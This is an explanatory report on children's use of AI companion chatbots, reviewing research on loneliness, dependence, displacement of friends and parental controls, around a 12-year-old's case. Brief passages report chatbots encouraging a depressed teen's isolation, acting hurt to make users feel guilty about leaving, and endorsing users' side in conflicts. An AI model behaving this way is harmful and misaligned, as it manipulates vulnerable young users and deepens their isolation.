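The Rithm Project has a rival explanation. It surveyed 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 for a March 2026 report, which the education news outlet The 74 covered in *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’*. The researchers asked respondents how many friends they had, how many adults they could turn to, how often they could "be real" with people and how often they felt like a burden when they asked for help. They also asked about risky AI use, which included turning to AI before people when upset or alone, feeling a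 growing urge to use it and being emotionally attached to it.

Lee told the Center for the Developing Adolescent panel that feeling unable to be vulnerable with others was the best predictor of risky use. Her team had expected the most isolated young people to report the most. Kashyap Rajesh, a Cornell student who consulted on the report, told The 74 that feeling like a burden, feeling unable to be oneself and having nobody to turn to predicted dependent use, while the number of friends and even loneliness barely did.

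The contrast is clearest among the 18% who used AI for personal and emotional support, whom the researchers divided into "social processors" and "private processors". Both groups tended to say they had lots of friends. Fisher reports in *What we miss when we’re missing relationship data* that most social processors always had someone to turn to, but only 7% of private processors did. Private processors were also more than twice as likely to feel the urge to use AI more and more. One 24-year-old man told the researchers that he had gone back to AI after realizing people were tired of hearing him complain about the same thing.

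The burden account has some weaknesses. Having nobody to turn to is an item on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, so part of what the Rithm researchers contrast with loneliness is actually loneliness. The predictor also overlaps with the outcome, because someone who feels unable to take a problem to people will, almost by definition, take it to AI first if they use AI at all, and the survey counts that as risky.

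People who rarely or never use AI further complicate the comparison. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* reports that they were the most socially isolated group in the survey and had the lowest socioeconomic status. If the analysis included them, they would have weakened any link between loneliness and risky use, because people can't become dependent on something they don't use.

Feeling like a burden doesn't always go with risky use either. Groos, who worked on the survey, reports that LGBTQ+ respondents felt like a burden more often than others but had the lowest rates of nearly every risky behavior. Abstention may explain this too, since 34% of them avoided AI on principle, compared with 13.5% of other respondents. The survey is correlational, and all its respondents were older than 12.

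Madelyn's friends were still calling, which makes a lack of friends a less likely explanation. She may still have been lonely, because people can have friends and feel alone. Feeling like a burden to her friends would also explain why she took her troubles elsewhere, but so would a falling-out with them or a dislike of video calls. It fits the known facts about as well as loneliness does, though there is no evidence that she ever felt that way. If she did, seeing her friends more often might not help much unless she could also confide in them.

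### Practicing for relationships or avoiding them

Talking to a chatbot can prepare someone to talk to a person. Lee told the panel that many survey respondents who had worked through their feelings with AI said they understood those feelings better afterward or felt more ready to discuss them with people in their lives. Some of the young people Hopelab interviewed had asked AI for help with a difficult conversation at work or an email to a grieving friend. A girl who is nervous about Zoe could practice an opening sentence with a chatbot several times before saying it aloud.

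Young people may also turn to chatbots to avoid being judged. One girl told Hopelab that she asked chatbots questions about her body because it was just her and the chatbot. Ice, of the Child Mind Institute, says a teenager can use a chatbot to explore parts of their identity that might not feel safe to show at school. Liem described a bisexual Muslim participant who got harsh answers on Reddit about what it meant to be both. ChatGPT gave him much the same answers more gently, and he found them easier to accept.

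Privacy is a weaker benefit of chatbots than many young people suppose. The company may hold the data and can suffer a breach, and a parent may read the log if a 12-year-old uses a family iPad. One of Hopelab's interviewees believed that a ChatGPT log was harmless if they deleted it or if only they could see it.

The main case against relying on chatbots in this way comes from a 2026 commentary in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* by Ha, two ASU colleagues and two high school students. ASU News called it a study in its headline, *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, but the commentary makes an argument and doesn't measure what chatbots do to anyone's skills. The commentary describes two risks. In "relational displacement", a teenager talks to a chatbot instead of having a difficult conversation with a friend, partner or parent, and so misses the practice.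 In "maladaptive relational learning", a teenager gets used to instant replies and constant validation and comes to expect the same from people.

Ha's work with couples somewhat supports the idea that teenagers need the practice, but the claim that chatbot users get less of it is weaker. A girl who writes to a chatbot about Zoe at midnight might otherwise have lain awake, in which case she has missed no conversation. She would lose practice only if the chatbot made her less likely to talk to Zoe the next day.

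Some anecdotal evidence supports the concern about expectations. One young adult told Hopelab that, after getting used to a chatbot's instant answers, they "started to get really irritated" when friends were slow to reply. The closest experimental evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that adults became less willing to repair a real relationship after a chatbot endorsed their side of a conflict. But that was after a single conversation, while the ASU researchers are concerned about skills that take years to develop.

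They don't want to discourage AI use altogether. They accept that it can help teenagers who are rural, disabled or LGBTQ+, or who have little access to counseling, and they suggest that a well-designed chatbot could steer users toward other people. Ha is now recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study that will collect data from their phones. The study could start to show whether participants who confide in chatbots handle conflict differently, though it will probably include few 12-year-olds.

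## Whether chatbot companionship makes children lonelier

Searches up to early December 2026 found no paper or report giving the sample, questions or figures of the UNC survey in the Wall Street Journal article. It is therefore unclear how strong the survey's links with loneliness, anxiety and depression were, or what caveats the researchers gave.

The survey in the article is easy to confuse with a different study from the same university. Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026), in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, analyzed what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into AI apps on their phones and tablets. Anne Maheux is a psychologist at UNC, and Eva Telzer is one of her co-authors. The researchers got the text from a parental monitoring app made by Aura, where several of them work, and had no data on mood or loneliness.

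Their study does suggest that Madelyn's habit was unusual. The typical child used AI apps on only four days during the study and sent about six messages per app on those days. The researchers labelled each day's set of messages to an app by theme. About 62% of these sets involved using AI as a tool, and only 6% involved talking to it like a friend.

Maheux's team was launching a longitudinal study of digital risks at the time of UNC's *Psychology researcher talks about teens and generative AI* (2025). In it, she said she suspected that students who felt lonely at school and turned to a chatbot for friendship or romance were more likely to have poor mental health outcomes than students who used one to learn. On that view, the loneliness comes first, and the chatbot may then make things worse.

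### Three explanations for the same figures

If children who use chatbots for company are lonelier than other children, the chatbots may be the cause, either by replacing time with friends or by encouraging the children to withdraw. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), cites a test in which 90% of companion and emotionally supportive chatbots supported a depressed adolescent's plan to isolate themselves and talk only to AI companions.

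Loneliness may instead lead children to chatbots. In survey figures that Etzioni cites in *What kids tell chatbots but not you*, one in eight children who used chatbots said they talked to one because they had no one else. Among vulnerable children, it was nearly one in four.

Another factor, such as depression, may also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. *Adolescent loneliness in the United States*, which followed children over time, reports that depressive symptoms in late childhood had the clearest link to loneliness by mid-adolescence. A depressed girl might lose touch with her friends and also start confiding in a chatbot because she lies awake at night. Feeling like a burden could also cause both. In the Rithm Project's survey, it predicted risky AI use better than loneliness did.

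An invented example shows why a single survey can't separate these explanations. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 children are lonely, and that loneliness draws children to chatbots: 40% of the lonely children use one for company, compared with 20% of the rest. The chatbots have no effect on anyone's loneliness. A survey would find:

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot for company | 80 | 160 | 240 |
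| Don't | 120 | 640 | 760 |

A third of the users are lonely, compared with 16% of the non-users. A reporter could truthfully write that children who use chatbots for company are twice as likely to be lonely.

The same table could arise if chatbots did cause loneliness. Suppose that 16% of children would be lonely without chatbots, and that 240 of the children start using one for reasons unrelated to loneliness, such as owning an iPad. About 38 of the 240 would have been lonely anyway, so the table would result if chatbots made another 42 lonely.

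Depression could produce it too. Suppose 200 of the children are depressed. Of these, 60% are lonely and 56% use a chatbot for company, compared with 10% and 16% of the other 800. Suppose also that within each group, lonely and non-lonely children are equally likely to use a chatbot. The survey would still show 240 users, 80 of them lonely.

The difference matters to parents because taking the chatbots away would prevent 42 cases of loneliness if the chatbots had caused them, but none if loneliness or depression had led the children to use chatbots. In the second case, some children might also lose a source of comfort.

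More than one of these explanations can be true. A lonely girl might turn to a chatbot, see less of her friends and become lonelier still. The number of children counted as lonely also depends on where researchers set the threshold. In *Adolescent loneliness in the United States*, about 60% of adolescents said they weren't lonely, a third were sometimes lonely and fewer than one in ten were often lonely.

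### Surveys that question people once

The University of Ottawa survey provides real figures for the table, with serious emotional problems in place of loneliness. Among students who had sought emotional support from AI, 57.7% met the study's criteria for such problems, compared with 29.2% of those who hadn't. The students who had sought support also reported feeling lonelier and less valued by others. Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* describes the study as cross-sectional, with data from four school boards between May 2025 and March 2026.

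Combined with the number of users, these percentages imply that about 35% of students with serious emotional problems had sought support from AI, compared with 14% of other students. Even if AI had caused the entire gap between users and non-users, it would account for only about one in six of the students with serious emotional problems.

The gap was also much smaller after the researchers adjusted for other differences between students. Serious emotional problems were nearly twice as common among the users before the adjustment and 26% more common after it. If AI had caused all of the remaining difference, it would account for about 7% of the students with serious problems.

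Either figure could be closer to the truth. Medical Dialogues describes the remaining link as separate from loneliness, so the researchers apparently adjusted for loneliness. That makes sense if lonely students turn to AI and also have more emotional problems for reasons other than AI. But if AI makes students lonelier and the loneliness makes them depressed, adjusting for loneliness leaves out part of the harm.

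Kamilla Bonnesen, a postdoctoral fellow who worked on the study, says the result doesn't mean AI is causing these struggles. She suggests using AI this way may be a sign that a young person needs more human connection and support. The survey also found that students who used AI a lot for schoolwork were more likely to use it for emotional reasons. A child may start confiding in a chatbot partly because she already uses it for homework.

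Difficulty getting care is another possible common cause. Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field AI Emotional Support* (2026) cites a nationally representative study by the JED Foundation and Surgo Health. In that study, about one in eight young people who reported mental health struggles had used generative AI to discuss their mental health, and those who faced barriers to care were the most likely to do so. A teenager who can't get an appointment with a counselor may stay unwell longer and also turn to a chatbot. In a survey, it could then look as if the chatbot had kept her unwell.

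NPR also reported that how children use chatbots is tied to their mental health, and their purpose does seem to matter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Lives of Young Adults* (Maheux, Maes and Buck, 2026) found that young adults who used AI for learning and exploration had less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Nagata and colleagues, apparently describing the same study, add that those who used it for social and emotional support had more depression and anxiety. The young men in this group were also lonelier, but the young women weren't.

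These results are evidence against the idea that talking to a chatbot is harmful whatever the subject. They don't show that companionship causes the harm, because people who feel fine have less reason to ask a chatbot for comfort.

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports the opposite link among older adults in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, especially if they had few human connections. Among the users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier. This study was also cross-sectional, so it can't show whether using AI made people less lonely. The users may have been less lonely because they were healthier, or because they had a grandchild who visited and set up the chatbot.

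How much people use a companion chatbot may matter less for their loneliness than their personality and social network. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and built a statistical model that explained about half of the variation in their loneliness. The amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of a person's social network and problematic use played a part. The survey included only regular users, so it can't show how they differ from people who don't use companion chatbots.

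A study of Character.AI users by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, gives more cause for concern. People who used the chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, and the link was stronger among those who used them intensively (coefficient −0.31, 95% interval −0.56 to −0.06) or disclosed a lot about themselves (−0.38, −0.63 to −0.14). The intervals are wide, so either difference could be small.

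The result on disclosure surprised the researchers, because confiding in another person usually has the opposite effect. Zhang and Zhao suspect confiding in a chatbot doesn't help because it can't share anything personal in return and may respond badly to emotional messages. Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack", which relieves loneliness for a while without providing what people need in the long run.

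A simpler possibility is that people in serious trouble have more to disclose. Someone whose parents are divorcing will probably tell a chatbot more than someone who had a dull day, and will probably be less happy too. Because the participants were adults, the study also can't show what happens to 12-year-olds who confide in Character.AI.

### Which comes first

Longitudinal studies give a better idea of whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the 2,149 participants, half of them British, had an average age of 40 and answered up to four surveys, four months apart. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used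 a chatbot socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as looking for company.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. The first was a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. The second was a broader and more stable measure of social connection. People who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later fall in connection.

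Both measures suggest that lonely adults turn to chatbots, but only one suggests that chatbots make them lonelier. That finding may be a fluke, since answers to a single question tend to be noisy, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Or the broader measure may change too slowly to show a real effect within four months. Both results could also be right, because someone can keep the same friends and still feel more alone.

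The results also call for caution because fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, and everyone reported their chatbot use from memory. Folk and Dunn did take account of major life events, such as a breakup or a move, that might have made people both lonelier and more interested in chatbots. These events weren't associated with a later rise in chatbot use, so they are a less likely common cause, but depression or a long-standing difficulty in confiding in people could still be one.

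The most relevant study of children near Madelyn's age is an older one from China. For *AI Technology panic* (2024), Huang, Lai and colleagues surveyed 3,843 students, with an average age of 13, twice in 2022, in the spring and autumn semesters. They measured depression, anxiety and dependence on AI, using statements such as "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence." They then tested whether spring depression predicted autumn dependence among students who started out equally dependent, and whether spring dependence predicted autumn depression among students who started out equally depressed. They did the same for anxiety.

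| Spring measure | Autumn measure | Standardized coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 (not significant) |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | 0.018 (not significant) |

A coefficient of 0.104 means that when two students differed by one standard deviation in depression, the more depressed one typically ended up about a tenth of a standard deviation more dependent on AI, a modest difference. The sample was large enough to make a big average effect of dependence on later depression unlikely. The published figures imply that the coefficient for this effect was probably below about 0.05.

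Huang and colleagues also asked students why they used AI. Wanting to escape problems and wanting to avoid being alone each helped explain why depressed students became more dependent on it, whereas wanting entertainment or information didn't. This fits the idea that lonely or unhappy children use AI for company. But the two motives explained very little of the link between depression and later dependence, with indirect effects of 0.008 and 0.005, compared with 0.104 for the whole link.

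Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about AI is unnecessary at present, but their evidence has little bearing on today's chatbots. Their definition of AI included voice assistants such as Siri, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. The dates are also puzzling, because the definition students read, as printed in the paper, mentions ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot released in March 2023, after both surveys had supposedly finished. The researchers also didn't measure loneliness, and a child can depend on AI for homework without treating it as a friend.

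Later work relies heavily on the study by Huang and colleagues. Nagata and colleagues write that, across studies, existing symptoms are more consistently linked to greater AI use and dependence than AI use is to a later decline in mental health, but they cite only the Huang study for this. They also describe the evidence on adolescents as mostly cross-sectional, and think AI use and symptoms may each influence the other.

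The Chinese study strengthens the case that depression is a common cause of loneliness and dependence on AI. Depressive symptoms came before loneliness in *Adolescent loneliness in the United States* and before dependence on AI in the study by Huang and colleagues. If both results hold for children who use chatbots for company, depression could explain much of the link between chatbot companionship and loneliness.

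*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which surveyed Chinese students three times, suggests that chatbots might both help and harm the same person. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But students who felt more supported also became more anxious about social interaction, and this anxiety predicted more loneliness later.

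That interpretation is speculative. The researchers tried a stricter model to separate lasting differences between students from changes within each student, but it didn't produce a stable result. Students who are always anxious around people may value a chatbot's support most. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) proposes a different route to harm, in which sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being because people interact less with other people.

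On this evidence, Madelyn is more likely to have been lonely before she took to the chatbot than to have become lonely because of it. The chatbot may well have added to her loneliness afterwards, but the best support for that comes from a single question put to adults. A parent therefore has reason to take the possibility seriously but not to assume it.

### What happens when researchers assign people to a chatbot

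Randomised trials avoid the main problem with all these studies, because lonely or depressed people are about equally likely to end up in each group.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for 10 minutes a day for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. In a follow-up four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

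This is good evidence against a large, rapid effect in either direction, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. Participants spent only three and a half hours with the chatbot, which a child with an hour of iPad time a day could do in four days.

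Effects may also differ between people even when the average is zero. In the same trial, participants with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported that it influenced their dealings with other people more. The adolescents Kim and colleagues surveyed also saw the relational chatbot as more human-like, so a lonely child with such a chatbot might be more affected than the average participant, for better or worse. But Guingrich and Graziano couldn't randomly assign how much people wanted connection, so this part of their evidence has the same weaknesses as a survey.

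In a larger trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice for four weeks, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. At the end, they found no significant effects of these assignments on loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use.

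Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. It does suggest that the subject of conversation made little difference to loneliness over four weeks. Personal conversations, probably the closest to Madelyn's, had no detectable effect compared with the other kinds. But use was fairly light, averaging about 11 messages per person per day.

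Fang and colleagues also found that participants who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The trial was randomised, but participants decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot, and the lonelier ones may have decided to use it more. This is the trial's most relevant finding for a child who spends all her screen time with a chatbot, but it is also the weakest evidence that chatbot use causes harm.

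Therapeutic chatbots guide people through structured exercises, such as those used in cognitive behavioral therapy (a treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits). According to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, the evidence that these programs reduce symptoms in the short term is stronger than the evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness. The review still describes the results for therapeutic chatbots as promising but mixed, and notes that many of the earlier studies of depression were small.

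Coaching a teenager through an exercise is different from keeping her company, so a chatbot's success at coaching doesn't show parents that it would make a good companion. According to the same review, dependence and displacement are documented for some groups of users, but nobody has yet measured how often chatbots cause them across the population.

Feeling better after a conversation is also different from being less lonely months later. A girl might feel calmer every time she tells a chatbot about Zoe and still be just as lonely at the end of term. To find out whether she would have been better off with human company, researchers would have to compare chatbots with people, as one trial did with a fellow student. Guingrich and Graziano used word games as the comparison, and Fang and colleagues used other versions of the chatbot. The participants in these last two trials were also adults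 who talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to, rather than 12-year-olds who wanted someone to talk to.

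## When a chatbot takes the place of friends

The declined FaceTime calls are the most visible sign in Madelyn's story that the chatbot had come between her and her friends. Displacement means that time with a chatbot takes the place of time with people. Whether this happened depends on what a child would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe. If Madelyn would have been watching videos, for example, the chatbot displaced the videos and not her friends.

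A chatbot can fit into a child's life in other ways. She may see her friends as much as before and use the chatbot as well, for example in the evening after they have gone offline. She may use it to rehearse what to say to Zoe before calling her. Or she may have withdrawn from her friends before she started using the chatbot, which then filled time she was already spending without them.

These can overlap. A girl who rehearses a call every evening but never makes it is avoiding it. The "relational displacement" in the *Lancet* commentary by Ha and colleagues is narrower than displacement in general, because it concerns difficult conversations. A teenager could take every serious problem to a chatbot and still spend as many hours with friends as before.

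### What a daily limit does

Suppose a girl gets 60 minutes of iPad time a day, and her friends can call her only on the iPad. If she spends 40 minutes with a chatbot, she has at most 20 left for calls. With no limit, she could spend the same 40 minutes with the chatbot, skip a television program and talk to her friends for as long as she liked.

Whether the chatbot replaces any of her calls depends on how she used to spend the hour. If she spent 10 minutes on calls and 50 on videos, she can fit in the chatbot and keep all her calls. If she spent 30 minutes on calls, she must give up at least 10 of those minutes. If the chatbot takes the whole hour, she has no time left for calls.

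Madelyn's case sounds like the last of these, if her friends called on the same iPad. That would be displacement, but her screen-time limit would be part of the cause. Her refusals would then be weaker evidence of how much she valued her friends than the same refusals from a child with unlimited screen time.

A one-hour limit also keeps chats from taking up a Saturday afternoon the girl could spend at a friend's house, unless she no longer wants to go. A parent can test how much the limit matters by not counting calls towards it. If the girl starts answering them, the limit was probably the main obstacle.

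### Three girls who don't pick up

In a hypothetical example, three 12-year-olds each decline a FaceTime call while talking to a chatbot. A parent watching would see the same thing each time, but their reasons differ. Nora prefers the chatbot, which answers at once and will always talk about her. Priya has quarreled with the friend who is calling. Ellie finds conversation so stressful that she stopped answering calls months before she tried a chatbot.

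A few further observations could help to tell them apart:

| What a parent could check | Nora | Priya | Ellie |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she stopped answering | After she took up the chatbot | After the quarrel | Before she took up the chatbot |
| Whose calls she declines | Anyone's, while she is chatting | Mainly those of the friends involved | Nearly everyone's, at any time |
| What she does when the chatbot is unavailable | Often answers | Still declines | Still declines, but may text back |
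| How she responds to an invitation | Usually goes | Asks who else is coming | Makes excuses |

The dates are probably the most useful, because a parent can often get them from the recent calls list and the chat log without relying on anyone's memory. They aren't conclusive, because Priya might have quarreled with her friend the same week she discovered the chatbot, and Ellie's anxiety might have grown too slowly to have a clear starting date. Asking the girl why she didn't answer could settle the question faster, if she is willing to say.

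Only Nora's chatbot has clearly taken the place of her friends, but the other two girls may not be better off. If Priya's chatbot keeps telling her she was right, she may be slower to make up, as the adults were in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Ellie might use hers to practice for a call, or having it might make avoiding the call easier.

Madelyn's mother mentioned friends in the plural, which makes a quarrel with one girl slightly less likely, though a whole group can fall out over a party. Otherwise, the known facts fit Nora, Priya and Ellie about equally well.

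### Time with friends and time with chatbots

Few teenagers appear to spend more time with AI companions than with friends. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports on a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. Of these, 758 had used an AI companion, which could include ChatGPT or Claude if they used it as one. Among those 758, 80% spent more time with friends, 13% spent about the same amount of time with each, and 6%, or about 4% of all the teenagers surveyed, spent more time with AI companions.

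The 80% is less reassuring than it looks, because the survey counted anyone who had tried a companion even once. While 72% of the teenagers had tried one, only 52% used one at least a few times a month, so more than a quarter of the "users" hardly used them. We would expect those teenagers to spend more time with their friends. Madelyn used her chatbot every day, and 13% of the teenagers surveyed also used companions daily, but Robb and Mann don't separately report how daily users' time with companions compares with their time with friends.

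The question also compared time with friends to time with a chatbot, whereas displacement is a change in time with friends. A boy who used to spend 15 hours a week with friends and now spends eight with them and five with a chatbot belongs to the 80%, although the chatbot may have replaced several hours with friends. A girl who has no friends and uses a chatbot for ten minutes a week is counted in the 6%, even though it hasn't replaced anyone. The survey is good evidence that teenagers rarely replace their friends wholesale, but it doesn't measure how many see a little less of them.

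A third of the teenage users had at some point talked to an AI companion instead of a real person about something important or serious. About half of those had done so only once or twice, and 4% of all users did it frequently. This is close to what Ha and colleagues mean by relational displacement, though some of these teenagers may have told a friend later.

Some evidence also suggests that rehearsing social skills with a chatbot can help. Among users, 39% said they had applied a social skill in real life after practicing it with an AI companion, most often starting a conversation (18%). About one in ten had used this practice to apologize or resolve a conflict. But 60% said they didn't practice social skills with AI, and the teenagers who did may have managed just as well without it.

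Common Sense Media interpreted its survey in two different ways, and the survey doesn't establish either. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) quotes the organization's chief executive, James Steyer, describing a generation "replacing human connection with machines", but it also takes the 80% to mean that teenagers "prioritize real friendships". Teenagers said how they divided their time, and someone can spend all day at school with friends and look forward mainly to the chatbot.

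Gallup's study, published in November 2026 with the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab, asked about friendships and AI. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that it surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the median country, 93% had a close in-person friend and 37% had a close friend they knew only online. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) adds that 33% had used AI as a companion.

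These figures imply that most young people who use AI for company have a close friend. Only about 7% had no close in-person friend, so even if all of them used AI as a companion, they would be only about a fifth of those who did. This calculation is rough because the 93% who had a close friend is a median across countries, but a modest error wouldn't change the conclusion. Madelyn's friends were still calling, so she may have been a fairly typical user in that respect.

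However, someone can have a close friend and still see less of her. Gault quotes the Gallup researchers as saying their results don't establish "whether AI companionship supplements or substitutes for human relationships". Gault also reports that digital friendships complemented in-person ones, but that finding is about friendships with people online, not with AI.

In Gallup's survey, six in ten respondents often or always scrolled through online content when they felt lonely, and scrolling was more common than spending time with someone in person. For many of them, a chatbot might therefore take time from scrolling before it took any from friends. But in 14 of the 16 countries, Gallup used non-random online samples, which may overrepresent people who spend a lot of time online.

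### Accounts of substitution on Reddit

Surveys with fixed questions give little idea of what displacement is like for a teenager. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) looked for descriptions of it in 3,930 Reddit posts. The Drexel University researchers used a language model to extract quotations and a clustering program to group the quotations by topic, then read and labeled the topics themselves.

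One user posted about chatting almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another, who resembles Nora, wrote that real people had a harder time meeting their expectations because the chatbot already gave them most of what they wanted.

A chatbot can also displace friends by making a child feel guilty. One user's chatbot character acted upset whenever the user planned to be away for a while. Another user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real. A child who feels this guilt might decline a friend's call that she would have enjoyed because she feels bad about leaving the chatbot. Madelyn's chat log would show whether her chatbot acted upset or hurt in this way.

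The posts also describe cases where rehearsing with a chatbot helped. One user practiced romantic conversations and then felt confident enough to tell a crush about their feelings. Others used fictional scenes to describe panic or painful experiences that they found hard to explain directly.

Namvarpour and colleagues assigned 844 of the posts, or about 21%, to a group of topics about emotional dependence and its effects on relationships and well-being. We can't infer from this that a fifth of teenage users are dependent, because people choose whether to post, and someone whose friendships are suffering has more to write about than someone who only chatted briefly.

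The researchers' search then favored the same kind of post. They started with 895,600 posts and scored them by keywords, with extra points for combinations such as attachment and social impairment. They told the language model to prioritize quotations about dependence, loneliness and the replacement of human support. This makes sense for a study of what overreliance is like, but it means the posts can't be used to estimate how common overreliance is.

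An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a chatbot has displaced friends for 100 of 10,000 teenage users, or 1%. Half of those 100 post once on Reddit about their chatbot, compared with 1% of the other 9,900. That makes 50 posts from the affected teenagers and 99 from the rest, so the affected teenagers wrote about a third of the posts. If a keyword search keeps all 50 but only a quarter of the 99, their posts make up about two-thirds of what remains. Namvarpour and colleagues say their results don't estimate prevalence.

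In *AI Is Turning Too Human*, Zhu (2026) searched the forum r/teenagers more broadly for posts about AI and classified 11,083 of them by theme. The largest theme, with 37% of posts, was everyday and social use, where teenagers mostly used AI as an adviser or editor within their existing activities and relationships. One teenager followed a chatbot's advice on a date and then warned others on the forum never to do the same.

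Zhu's posts on companionship include one from a teenager who used Character.AI because they had "no one else to talk to", which suggests that the isolation came first. Another poster, who told the chatbot everything but kept experiences from the people around them, asked, "Why does a robot understand me more than my friends and family?" Friends and family can hardly understand someone as well as a chatbot does if only the chatbot hears about those experiences. Madelyn's chatbot may have "understood" her partly for the same reason.

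These posts can't show how often chatbots take the place of friends either. But they make it very likely that this happens to some teenagers, and that others use chatbots because they are already isolated or to prepare for talking to people.

### What the evidence covers at age 12

At 12, Madelyn is too young for all four studies. Robb and Mann surveyed teenagers aged 13 to 17, and Gallup surveyed people aged 15 and over. Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to find posts that seemed to be by 13-to-17-year-olds, but didn't verify anyone's age. Zhu studied a forum for teenagers.

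The results may not carry over to younger children. A 12-year-old may depend on a parent for both screen time and a ride to a friend's house, while a 15-year-old with a phone can often message friends whenever she likes. Madelyn was about eight when ChatGPT came out, and the teenagers in the 2025 survey were at least 10. In CBS News' *More teens say they're using AI for friendship*, 17-year-old Bruce Perry said he was glad AI companions hadn't existed when he was younger. He worried that a child who grew up with AI might see no reason to go to the park or make a friend.

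A newer Common Sense Media survey does include 12-year-olds. SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) reports that the polling firm surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, inviting them through their parents. About one in ten sometimes felt AI understood them better than most people do, rising to 19% among daily users, according to Local News Matters. Children who had a harder time making friends turned to chatbots for support more often and were more likely to practice social skills with them.

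That last result could reflect either rehearsal or a withdrawal that began before the chatbot, but none of these figures compare children's time with friends before and after they started using a chatbot. They also combine all ages from 9 to 17. If the ages were evenly spread, only about 130 of the children were 12, too few for a precise estimate of something as uncommon as spending more time with a chatbot than with friends.

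## Cutting off the internet and arranging meetups

Madelyn's mother removed the chatbot by cutting off the internet, and gave her daughter time with friends by arranging meetups. These steps had different aims, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A girl who loses her chatbot may still spend the weekend alone, and seeing friends every Saturday may not stop her from confiding only in a chatbot.

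Repasky cut off the internet and arranged meetups at the same time, so if Madelyn became less lonely, nobody could tell which step had helped or whether she would have improved anyway. Loneliness rises and falls, and parents tend to act when it looks worst, so the next month is often better whatever they do. A family that wanted to learn more could arrange the meetups first and remove the chatbot a few weeks later if it still seemed to be a problem.

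### Ways to take a chatbot away

Researchers call limits, blocks and bans restrictive mediation. They contrast it with active mediation, in which parents talk with a child about what she does online, and co-use, in which they do it with her. The options differ mainly in what else they take away:

| Measure | Effect on the chatbot | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Full internet cut-off | Stops it on that device | Also stops FaceTime, messages and online homework |
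| Blocking one app | Stops it, unless she uses the website or another chatbot | Few |
| Daily time limit | Shortens use | Calls may have to compete with the chatbot for time |
| Approval for new apps | Stops new apps, but not ones she already has | A parent must review every request |
| Discussion | May change how she uses it | Depends on her willingness to talk |

For a girl whose friends call on FaceTime, cutting off the internet ends the calls as well as the chatbot conversations. Blocking only the chatbot's app and website would have left the calls working, but the parent has to know which chatbot to block, and the child can switch to another one. A full cut-off takes no technical skill and is harder to get around, which may be why a worried parent would choose it.

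Requiring a parent's approval for app downloads, a narrower control, worked for Chelsea Redeker (2026), who describes it in a Newsweek essay, *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on*. Her daughter, then about 7, was playing a marble-rolling game when an advertisement offered her an AI friend. When she tapped to download the app, an approval request went to Redeker's phone. She then came upstairs to ask for the app, explaining that she could talk to it about her day when her mother wasn't around, though Redeker is a stay-at-home mother and was always around.

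Redeker refused. She told her daughter that the "friend" was a computer with no feelings, made to keep her talking as long as possible. She also put both children's iPads in a closet. After about a week of tantrums, she writes, the children stopped asking for them and began to play outside, do crafts and run around with the neighbors. They now get the iPads only for flights and long drives.

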